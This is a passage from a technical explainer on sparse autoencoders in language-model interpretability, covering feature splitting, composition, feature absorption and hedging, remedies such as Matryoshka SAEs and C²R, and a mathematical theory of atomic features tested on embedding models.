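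A commenter questioned whether the SAEs had failed. An SAE receives only activations, and if colours and shapes never occur apart, the same activations could be described as built from the pairs. The experimenters would then be choosing to call the colours and shapes "true". Anders accepted that the SAEs may have had no way to learn the original parts, but thought this would be a problem in a language model. If an SAE had three latents for "the" in three contexts, he argued, we would not know how to recover a feature for "the" from them. The commenter's objection is weaker for the second experiment, because the parts did occur alone in it.

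SAEs do sometimes recover the parts. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports a test in which an SAE with four latents perfectly recovered four features in 50 dimensions when the features occurred independently. The SAE made errors when one feature occurred only alongside another, which is the condition for feature absorption. Commenters on the colour-and-shape experiment also mentioned earlier work in which SAEs had recovered many more features. Whether an SAE finds atomic parts therefore depends on how often the parts occur together and on how many latents the SAE has.

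Splitting can occur even when a feature has only two possible values. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, May 2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model represents whether the repeated name, John, came first or second at the start of the sentence. In one part of the network, the SAEs used ten or more latents for these two possibilities. Each latent fired on its own small group of sentences, and the groups had no clear meaning.

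The team called this over-splitting. It recurred with different random starting points and different training data, and the resulting latents resembled one another more than expected by chance, so the SAEs were not simply fitting noise. The researchers then reproduced it in a toy model whose activations form two round clouds. The ideal SAE would have two latents, one for each cloud, but an SAE with enough randomly chosen latents has a lower loss for any value of λ and any amount of data. The researchers allow that the two-way distinction may not belong to the best sparse description of the real network's activations. Even so, the toy model shows that a cluster of related latents can arise from a single simple distinction.

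### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs trained on real language models find canonical units, which are unique, complete and indivisible. They tested completeness by SAE stitching, in which they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. They used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, and two trained on Google's small Gemma 2 2B model, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

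If adding a latent to the smaller SAE reduces the error, the smaller SAE was missing some information, and the researchers call the latent novel. If adding it increases the error, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now included twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent. To use a reconstruction latent, they had to remove the latents in the smaller SAE that carried the same information.

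Testing every possible exchange would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They chose these thresholds after measuring the effect of adding latents one at a time.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent. Differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the missing counterparts, because 94 per cent of latents had a close counterpart when the researchers compared SAEs of equal size.

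The threshold is a rough guide. A latent that merged three perpendicular features in equal parts would have a similarity of only 0.58 to each of them, so it would count as novel in GPT-2 even though it contained nothing new. But the researchers also directly measured the effects of adding latents, and most of those below the threshold reduced the error, so the smaller dictionaries were clearly incomplete. There was no sign that the largest was complete either, since the error was still falling when the dictionary size doubled from 49,152 to 98,304.

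Swapping in groups of reconstruction latents usually reduced the number of latents active at once, as expected if the new latents represent the same information more sparsely. Some reconstruction latents were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE, which is ordinary splitting. Others closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

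### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are indivisible by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four for each direction.

A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. To check such results more widely, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 randomly sampled latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from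 guessing.

The meta-latents pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from that SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This supports the idea that larger dictionaries contain combinations of features that smaller ones represent separately.

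It is less clear that the "Einstein" latent is composed of these meta-latents. The meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Some components also look more like associations than parts. For example, the meta-SAE split the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Bricken and colleagues' explanation of why similar features lie close together could also account for this result. If the network had one indivisible feature for each scientist and stored these features in similar directions, a meta-SAE would still find a shared "scientist" component.

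Leask and colleagues studied two small models that are now old, and tested the meta-SAE on only one of them. Their largest dictionary is far smaller than the one with 34 million latents trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task. When they used single latents to classify texts from eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset.

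### Training latents to be harder to break up

If a meta-SAE can detect composite latents, researchers can also use it to discourage them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and added a penalty to the main SAE's loss for each latent that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and near 0 for a very poor one. The main SAE moves its latents away from directions that are easy to reconstruct, the meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the new directions, and the two steps repeat.

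On GPT-2 Large, the best version reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5 per cent. Levinson also had a language model use each latent's description to tell real examples of its activity from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though only 51.6 per cent of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent. Replacing the real activations with reconstructions raised GPT-2 Large's prediction loss by 2.5 per cent with the ordinary SAE and by 3.1 per cent with the new one. A stronger penalty made both the correlations and the reconstruction error worse than in the ordinary SAE.

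The examples concern words with several senses. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the new one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". In Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" split into one for baking and two for web browsers, though Levinson describes the Gemma results as only indicative. These splits make sense, but they do not always make latents easier to describe. The original "too" latent scored 0.727, and its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174. Separating word senses also addresses a different problem from the blue square, because it produces narrower latents, while undoing a "blue square" latent should produce broader ones.

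*C²R* (2026) describes another remedy, a training term that encourages consistency across samples. It reports less composition and absorption in Gemma 2 2B and two models with about 8 billion parameters. The paper measures composition by how similar each latent's direction is to its nearest neighbour's. In the colour-and-shape example, this similarity is 0.5 for the nine latents and 0 for the six, so the measure detects composition there. But it would also penalize an SAE for correctly recovering two atomic features that the network stores in similar directions.

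### What splitting says about the network

SAE dictionaries, at least at the sizes tested, do not contain canonical units, but the network itself may still have smallest units rather than holistic representations. In the toy experiments, colours and shapes were separate parts by design, and SAEs still learned combinations of them. We would therefore expect splitting and composition whether or not a network has atomic features, so finding them is weak evidence either way.

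By the same reasoning, ever more specific latents are not evidence of ever smaller atoms. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that an SAE can score well on common evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents. They add that the strongest claims about a feature require researchers to intervene on it and measure how the network's behaviour changes. Bricken and colleagues found that narrower latents for "the" make different words more likely, but a combination of "the" and a topic would do this too. For example, the latent for "the" in machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while the one for abstract algebra and topology makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely.

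Composition is consistent with the decompositional view, since "blue square" is a complex meaning built from basic ones. But it undermines the habit of treating each labelled latent as a basic meaning. It also bears on whether a latent has the same trigger everywhere, because a latent that fires on all blue things may exist in a dictionary of one size but not in a larger one for the same network.

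A more informative test would use combinations that are rare or absent in the network's training data. If the network represents colour and shape separately, its activation for an unfamiliar coloured shape should be close to the sum of its usual directions for that colour and that shape, even if no SAE has a latent for the combination. Klindt and colleagues' arithmetic with the pink elephant was a test of this kind, and its single example favoured separate representations.

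## Feature absorption and latents that depend on the rest of the dictionary

Labels can stay accurate when a latent splits. In one SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, *A is for Absorption* found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Anyone who wants all the words that start with that letter can use both. In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on certain cases because a more specific latent's direction already includes the general one. These exceptions are harder to notice because most examples still fit the general latent's label.

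### How "short" absorbs "starts with S"

Suppose a network has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The second never occurs without the first. *A is for Absorption* calls such a pair a hierarchy, with "starts with S" as the parent and "short" as the child. Let their directions be perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $t$, and let each feature have strength 1 when present. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation for "sand" is $s$ and the activation for "short" is $s + t$.

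An SAE with two latents and no biases can reconstruct both words perfectly in two ways:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder of the "starts with S" latent | $s$ | $s - t$ |
| Decoder of the "starts with S" latent | $s$ | $s$ |
| Encoder of the "short" latent | $t$ | $\sqrt{2}\,t$ |
| Decoder of the "short" latent | $t$ | $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Firing strengths on "sand" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
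| Firing strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

With absorption, the encoder of the S latent subtracts the "short" direction. This makes no difference on "sand", where the latent fires at 1. On "short", the match with $s$ and the subtracted match with $t$ cancel, so the latent doesn't fire. The "short" latent then supplies both directions. Its decoder points halfway between them, and at a strength of 1.41 it adds exactly $s + t$. Neither the reconstruction error, which is zero, nor the S latent's decoder direction, which is still exactly $s$, shows that the S latent failed to fire on a word starting with S.

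The sparsity penalty favours the second solution. In the toy model of *A is for Absorption*, the parent is present in 25 per cent of inputs and the child in 5 per cent, always together with the parent. The parent therefore occurs alone in 20 per cent. Leaving out the factor λ, the average penalties are:

- without absorption: 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.30
- with absorption: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27

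With absorption, inputs that contain the child need one active latent instead of two. Both solutions have zero error, so the absorbed one has the lower loss for any λ above zero. The paper's proof leaves the length of the "short" direction out of the penalty and gets 0.25 instead of 0.27, but it reaches the same conclusion. It also covers intermediate cases, where the penalty falls as the "short" latent takes over more of $s$. Training can therefore move gradually from the correct solution to full absorption.

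The "blue square" latent lowered the penalty for the same reason, but it required a dictionary with extra latents for combinations. Absorption requires no extra latents, since the SAE has two either way. Absorption also prevents the two latents from firing together, which is consistent with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary has no latent that fires only alongside another.

When the researchers trained an SAE on this toy model, it learned the absorbed solution for the parent and child. SAEs without an L1 penalty also absorb features. In a second toy model, an average of 2.14 features were present at once, but the SAE could use only two latents per input on average. The SAE absorbed the parent feature, which lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90.

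Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied slightly between inputs, its latent still fired alongside the child's, but at 0.22 instead of 1. The "short" latent adds $s$ and $t$ in a fixed ratio, so the S latent has to make up any shortfall in $s$. If the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent did not fire. Absorption was also partial when the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, with the parent's latent firing at 0.67 when both were present. A weakly firing latent may therefore represent a feature that is fully present.

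### The missing "short" in Gemma 2 2B

To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers prompted Gemma 2 2B to give the first letters of words, with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a word's first letter from its activation. They then examined SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

In one SAE from layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 would mean it fired on every S word and nothing else). It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so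 it added a similar amount of the S direction.

The researchers then tested whether the model used this component. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the score for "S" fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while removing any other latent lowered it by well under 0.5. When they repeated the test after deleting the S component from latent 1085's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model had therefore used the S component of the "short" latent to identify the word's first letter.

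### Measuring the absorption rate

To count such cases automatically, the researchers first find the latent or latents that best identify a letter. They include several latents if the letter has split, as "L" did, so that ordinary splitting does not count as absorption. They then collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent but the probe is correct, and estimate the effect of removing each active latent. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is

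$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity (lower L0).

The measure is conservative because it counts absorption only when the general latents are completely inactive and a single latent dominates in their place. It therefore misses partial absorption and cases in which two or more latents together replace the general ones. It also cannot detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers, so changing the original word's activation has little effect.

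Zhang and colleagues found, however, that by this measure other latents had absorbed only 19 per cent of the tokens that first-letter latents missed. Some of the remaining misses occurred in SAEs with a low L0 that had no latent for a given letter. In other cases the model itself seemed to encode the letter weakly, as with certain Indonesian verbs. The absorbed share was higher, at 50 to 71 per cent, in TopK SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of at most 80.

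Zhang and colleagues also question whether an absorbing latent is a child of the general one. None of the 7,067 absorbing latents in their SAEs fired only on tokens where its supposed parent also fired. This is partly true by definition, because an absorbing latent fires where the parent does not. More informatively, about half of the tokens on which these latents fired did not start with the parent's letter. In one SAE, the latent for S missed 682 words, 306 of which had been absorbed by a single latent that responded to "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController". "Starts with S" and "contains st" overlap, but neither includes the other. A general latent can therefore lose cases to any more specific latent that overlaps with it.

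It is also unsafe to infer that two latents have related meanings because one fires only when the other does. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a latent that fired only when its supposed parent did, but in those cases the parent was weakly active and the text had nothing to do with the parent's concept.

### Labels that hold for one dictionary

Whether a general latent fires on a case can depend on which other latents the SAE has learned. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents for the same model, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. The label "female words" therefore fitted the first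 latent better than the second.

This dependence arises during training. Deleting the "short" latent from a trained ReLU SAE would not make the S latent fire on "short", because the S latent's encoder would still subtract the "short" direction. If the SAE had never learned a "short" latent, training would not have favored an S latent that excludes "short".

An accurate label for latent 6510 would be something like "starts with S, unless a more specific latent covers it". The label "starts with S" is wrong about when the latent fires. This kind of error matters to anyone using a latent to watch for deception, and it can also mislead someone using one to change the model's behaviour. *A is for Absorption* also silenced the latent for a word's first letter and activated the latent for another letter. In the best SAEs, this substantially shifted the model's answers, but the effect was complete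 for some words and absent for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

Absorption shows that a latent's trigger depends on its dictionary, which is why its label has to mention other latents. It is not evidence for holism about the network's own features. As with the coloured shapes, the toy model's features were atomic by design, and only the SAE combined their directions. If anything, the test on "short" is slight evidence against holism, because the probe's S direction, which the researchers had fitted to words in general, also carried the first letter of "short".

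A latent's direction can also depend on the rest of the dictionary. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a one-latent SAE on parent and child features that occurred as often as in the example above. The latent pointed mostly at the parent but included about a quarter as much of the child, an effect they call feature hedging. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction, this tilt lowers the average squared error from 0.05 to about 0.04. Adding a little of the child's direction reduces the error when the child is present by more than it increases the error when the child is absent.

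| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents for parent and child | Both | Parent only |
| What changes in the parent's latent | Encoder | Encoder and decoder |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |

If the SAE then gains a latent for the child, the parent's latent no longer needs the tilt. Chanin and colleagues looked for this effect in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing the training. The old latents' directions moved along those of the new latents by more than chance would explain. This happened even in SAEs with 65,536 latents, though the movement was much smaller than in small SAEs. In one SAE, they added a single latent, which came to respond to the loading of style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", a piece of web code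 used mainly to link style sheets.

### Choosing the right L0

Absorption becomes rarer as L0 rises, so one remedy is to let more latents fire. However, in *A is for Absorption*, the first-letter latents in high-L0 SAEs fired on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the correct L0 for an SAE is the average number of features actually present. In their toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, and with an L0 of 5, all of them did. Choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error would favor these mixed latents over the true features, because the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features with the same L0 had an error of 4.88.

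A low L0 also causes a latent to include negative amounts of features that tend not to occur with the one it represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could include a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with such a latent would push the model in directions that may not correspond to any concept. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAEs did best on classification tests at an L0 of around 200. The similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest at the correct L0 in the toy models, indicated about the same value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

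Their main results do not include an absorption rate, and there is reason to expect some absorption even at the correct L0. An L1 penalty rewards absorption at every λ. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but an SAE of a language model almost certainly has fewer latents than the model has features. If absorption frees a place among the active latents, the SAE can use that place to reconstruct something else.

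### Nested dictionaries and consistency across inputs

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption more directly. Bussmann and colleagues divide a dictionary into nested parts, each of which has to reconstruct every activation by itself. In their main experiment, the parts are the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors from all the parts.

In the example with "short", suppose that the innermost dictionary contains only the S latent. If this latent does not fire on "short", the inner reconstruction misses both $s$ and $t$, for a squared error of 2. If it fires, the reconstruction misses only $t$, for an error of 1. Five per cent of inputs contain the child, so not firing on them adds 0.05 to the average inner error. With the λ of 0.00003 that *A is for Absorption* used in its toy model, this increase is far larger than the reduction in the penalty.

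On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 5 per cent for the Matryoshka SAE and 49 per cent for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72 and took about 50 per cent longer to train. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and kept a general latent for female words that fired on both.

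However, the inner dictionaries are small, so they are prone to hedging. The S latent would tilt towards "short" if it were alone in its dictionary. Chanin and colleagues tried giving the inner levels less weight. Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the two roughly cancel at the right weight. Reducing the weight gave a nearly perfect dictionary in a toy model and better scores on several tests in Gemma 2 2B, but they expect some absorption and hedging to remain. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training also does not guarantee the same latents in another training run or at another L0.

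*C²R* instead adds a term that looks at many inputs together. For a pair of latents with similar directions, it squares each latent's firing strengths, adds them up over a batch, takes the square root, and sums the two results. Take 100 inputs from the toy model, 20 with the parent alone and five with both features:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 25 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 5 × 1.41 ≈ 27.1 |
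| Sum of square roots | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption, while the new term favours the correct solution. The training loss also weights each pair by how similar the two directions are, so the weight is zero for the correct latents, which are perpendicular, and 0.5 for the absorbed ones. The paper's guarantee is conditional because the sum rises with absorption only beyond a certain point, which in this example is when the "short" latent has taken more than a third of the parent's strength. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, 88.1 per cent of absorbing pairs met the condition.

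The remedies leave the following absorption rates:

| Model and L0 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | C²R | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 40 | 49% | 5% | – | Bussmann and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B, 100 | 19.1% | 3.6% | 6.6% | *C²R* |
| Llama 3 8B, 100 | 14.7% | 3.5% | 4.1% | *C²R* |
| Qwen3 8B, 100 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | *C²R* |

Both methods remove most of the absorption this test can detect, which suggests that much of it comes from the training objective. *C²R* presents its method as the better compromise because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately, but the difference is small. On a scale where 1 means the model's predictions are unchanged, the scores on Gemma 2 2B were 0.963 for C²R, 0.962 for BatchTopK and 0.960 for Matryoshka.

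All these rates come from the first-letter task, where researchers know the right answer for every word. For most labels the right answers aren't known, so exceptions are much harder to count. The training term in *C²R*, like its measure of composition, could penalize an SAE for separating two features that the network stores in similar directions. The paper leaves this risk for further study.

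## The mathematical case for stable atomic features

A latent's label can fail because of the other latents in its dictionary, but the network itself may still have fixed features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case so far that it does. They assume that such features exist, prove what SAEs of different sizes would then find, and test whether real SAEs find it.

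### When the data allow only one dictionary

There are usually many ways to write an activation as a sum of directions from a long list, called a dictionary, and many different dictionaries would work. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it, apart from trivial differences such as the order of its entries. Mathematicians worked out conditions for identifiability well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

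The simplest condition for a unique sparse description applies when the dictionary is already known. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains it in terms of the dictionary's spark, the size of the smallest set of directions that can cancel one another out. If the spark is more than 2K, an activation has at most one description that uses K directions or fewer. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark is more than 2K.

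The red, green and blue arrows cancel when all three are equally strong, so their spark is 3. The condition therefore guarantees a unique description for colours made from one arrow, but not from two. In the earlier example, colours made from two arrows had unique descriptions only because the amount of a colour cannot be negative.

An SAE must also learn the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which any sparse method that reconstructs the data must recover the original dictionary. Such results require varied data. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012), for example, assumes that each direction appears in each sample independently at random.

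*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar conditions to language models. It proves that simple SAEs can identify atoms under certain assumptions, but it cites instability and unreliable reconstruction as reasons to doubt that the features researchers usually extract are atoms.

### The postulate

Peng and colleagues turn the linear representation hypothesis into an exact claim. For every text $x$, the model's representation is

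$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Here each of the $M$ columns of $A$ is a unit vector giving the direction of one atomic feature, or atom. The list $z(x)$ gives the strength of each atom in the text. No strength is negative, and at most $K$ are above zero. This is the same kind of sum that an SAE's decoder computes, but with no reconstruction error.

The strengths must also be recoverable from the representation. For this, the researchers require a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

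$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}$$

This is stronger than the spark condition because it also rules out combinations of up to 2K directions that nearly cancel. Suppose two atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Subtracting one from the other corresponds to $v = (1, -1)$, which has length 1.41, while $Av$ has length 0.14. The ratio of $Av$'s length to $v$'s is 0.1, so the two atoms could not belong to the same dictionary if $\gamma$ were 0.2.

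The condition also keeps the postulate from being trivially true. Any representation can be written as an exact sum of directions if enough directions are allowed. But any $d+1$ directions in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so under the condition 2K cannot exceed $d$. A representation of 3,072 numbers can therefore have at most 1,536 active atoms.

The total number of atoms can be far larger, as in superposition. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the same researchers showed that this number can grow exponentially even if the next layer has to read each feature with a linear operation.

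### A unique efficient dictionary

The first theorem adds an assumption called richness. Every set of $K$ atoms must occur together in some texts, and their strengths must vary freely. Now take any rival dictionary that also reconstructs every representation exactly and satisfies the recoverability condition. The theorem proves that the rival is the atomic dictionary, perhaps in a different order, if any of the following holds:

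- it has the same number of entries and the same maximum number active per text
- it has a smaller maximum number active per text
- it has fewer entries and always uses fewer than 2K of them

A smaller exact dictionary is therefore possible only if it uses at least twice as many entries for some texts.

The case of two equally large dictionaries with K = 2 shows how the proof works. In the first dictionary, the vectors for texts with atoms 1 and 2 fill part of a plane, and those for texts with atoms 1 and 3 fill part of another. The second dictionary also uses two directions per text, so it can cover these planes only if a pair of its directions spans each one. The planes meet in a line along atom 1. The two pairs must share a direction, which has to lie along that line.

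The theorem relies on features varying separately as well as on sparsity. The "blue square" dictionary, which used one latent for each coloured shape where the dictionary of parts used two, is not a counterexample because its inputs were not rich. Each input had exactly one colour and one shape, always at strength 1. If blue varied between 0.2 and 1 while square stayed at 1, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce every case.

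### Why small dictionaries recover common atoms

The second theorem concerns dictionaries that have fewer latents than there are atoms and only approximate the representations.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from a window every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient for describing the two together, but describing a tree by itself takes two words, "nosidewalk sidewalktree", and a sidewalk by itself would need yet another word, such as "notree". The ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk" cover all three scenes. A person with a limited vocabulary therefore does better to adopt the most useful ordinary words than to invent combinations.

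To state this formally, let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. The tail $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all atoms after the first $m$. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

Here $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the number of latents or atoms. "Recovers" means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same texts. The SAE must have the right K and an error within a constant factor of the best possible. For any two atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other, and the strengths of active atoms must vary over their whole range. Unlike the first theorem, this one does not require every combination of atoms to occur.

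The guarantee is weak. Suppose the $i$th most common atom occurs in proportion to $1/i^2$ and the list of atoms is very long. The tail after $m$ atoms is then roughly proportional to $1/m$, so the condition becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. Since $C$ is greater than 1, the guarantee for a dictionary of 4,096 latents covers at most the 64 most common atoms. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations with known atoms. In one setting, 94 to 96 per cent of latents had a counterpart with a similar firing pattern in every larger dictionary.

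The theorem also considers only dictionaries that satisfy the recoverability condition, which ordinary SAE training does not enforce. This helps explain why its conclusion differs so much from that of Dorrell, who proved that splitting continues until there is a latent for every activation. Many of those latents would be almost parallel, which the recoverability condition rules out. Dorrell's result also assumes an L1 penalty, whereas the SAEs in this theorem may use up to K latents without a penalty. How researchers train a real SAE therefore determines which result describes it better.

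In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) add a training term that encourages a looser version of the condition, one that applies only to combinations of latents that occur in the data. They prove that separate training runs will produce nearly the same dictionary and firing strengths if reconstruction is accurate and the combinations are varied enough.

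They tested this on artificial data built from 4,096 known directions. With ordinary TopK SAEs, matched latents from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.61. This rose to 0.999 when the researchers allowed negative firing strengths and used a more powerful encoder. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same changes improved reconstruction but slightly lowered the similarity, from 0.81 to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is finding the best solution during training.

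### Parents and children

The second theorem does not cover hierarchies, because a child feature such as *labrador* never occurs without its parent, *dog*. The third theorem covers families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough, the SAE has a separate latent for each of the three features, and each latent fires on nearly the same texts as its feature.

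This theorem guarantees when the latents fire but not their directions. For a parent $p$ and child $c$ with directions $a_p$ and $a_c$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

for any number $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the "labrador" latent adds the labrador direction minus half the dog direction, and the "dog" latent fires more strongly on labradors to make up the difference. Both latents still fire on the same texts. A child feature can therefore have a definite trigger even when the data do not determine its direction.

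Setting $\lambda$ to −1 produces absorption. The child's latent then includes the whole parent direction, and the parent's latent fires at $z_p - z_c$, which is zero if the two features are equally strong. The theorem rules this out by allowing the child to be stronger than the parent, which would require the parent's latent to have a negative strength. In the earlier example with "short", both features always had strength 1, so absorption was possible. The theorem therefore shows that large dictionaries can avoid absorption if strengths vary in the right way, but not whether strengths vary that way in a real model.

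Peng and colleagues themselves proved restricted versions of the theorems and used AI to prove the final versions. They also provide proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The open question is therefore whether real models meet the theorems' assumptions.

### Tests on two embedding models

If the theory is right, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different texts should share latents, and large SAEs should have latents for both parent features and their children. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the paper, also predicted that different models would share features.

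The researchers tested two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and NVIDIA's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers so that a computer can compare it with other texts. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million embeddings. The number of latents active per text rose with dictionary size, from 32 to 128.

They counted a latent as persistent if every larger dictionary had a match for it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. No two latents could share the same match. They then retrained some of the smaller dictionaries with 128 active latents and compared them with the same larger dictionaries as before:

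| Dictionary size | Gemini, original | Nemotron, original | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

So many matches are very unlikely to occur by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Larger SAEs also had about as many broad latents as smaller SAEs, plus more narrow ones, so a larger dictionary does not simply replace every latent with narrower ones. By contrast, when the researchers sorted the same texts into more and more clusters, all of them became smaller.

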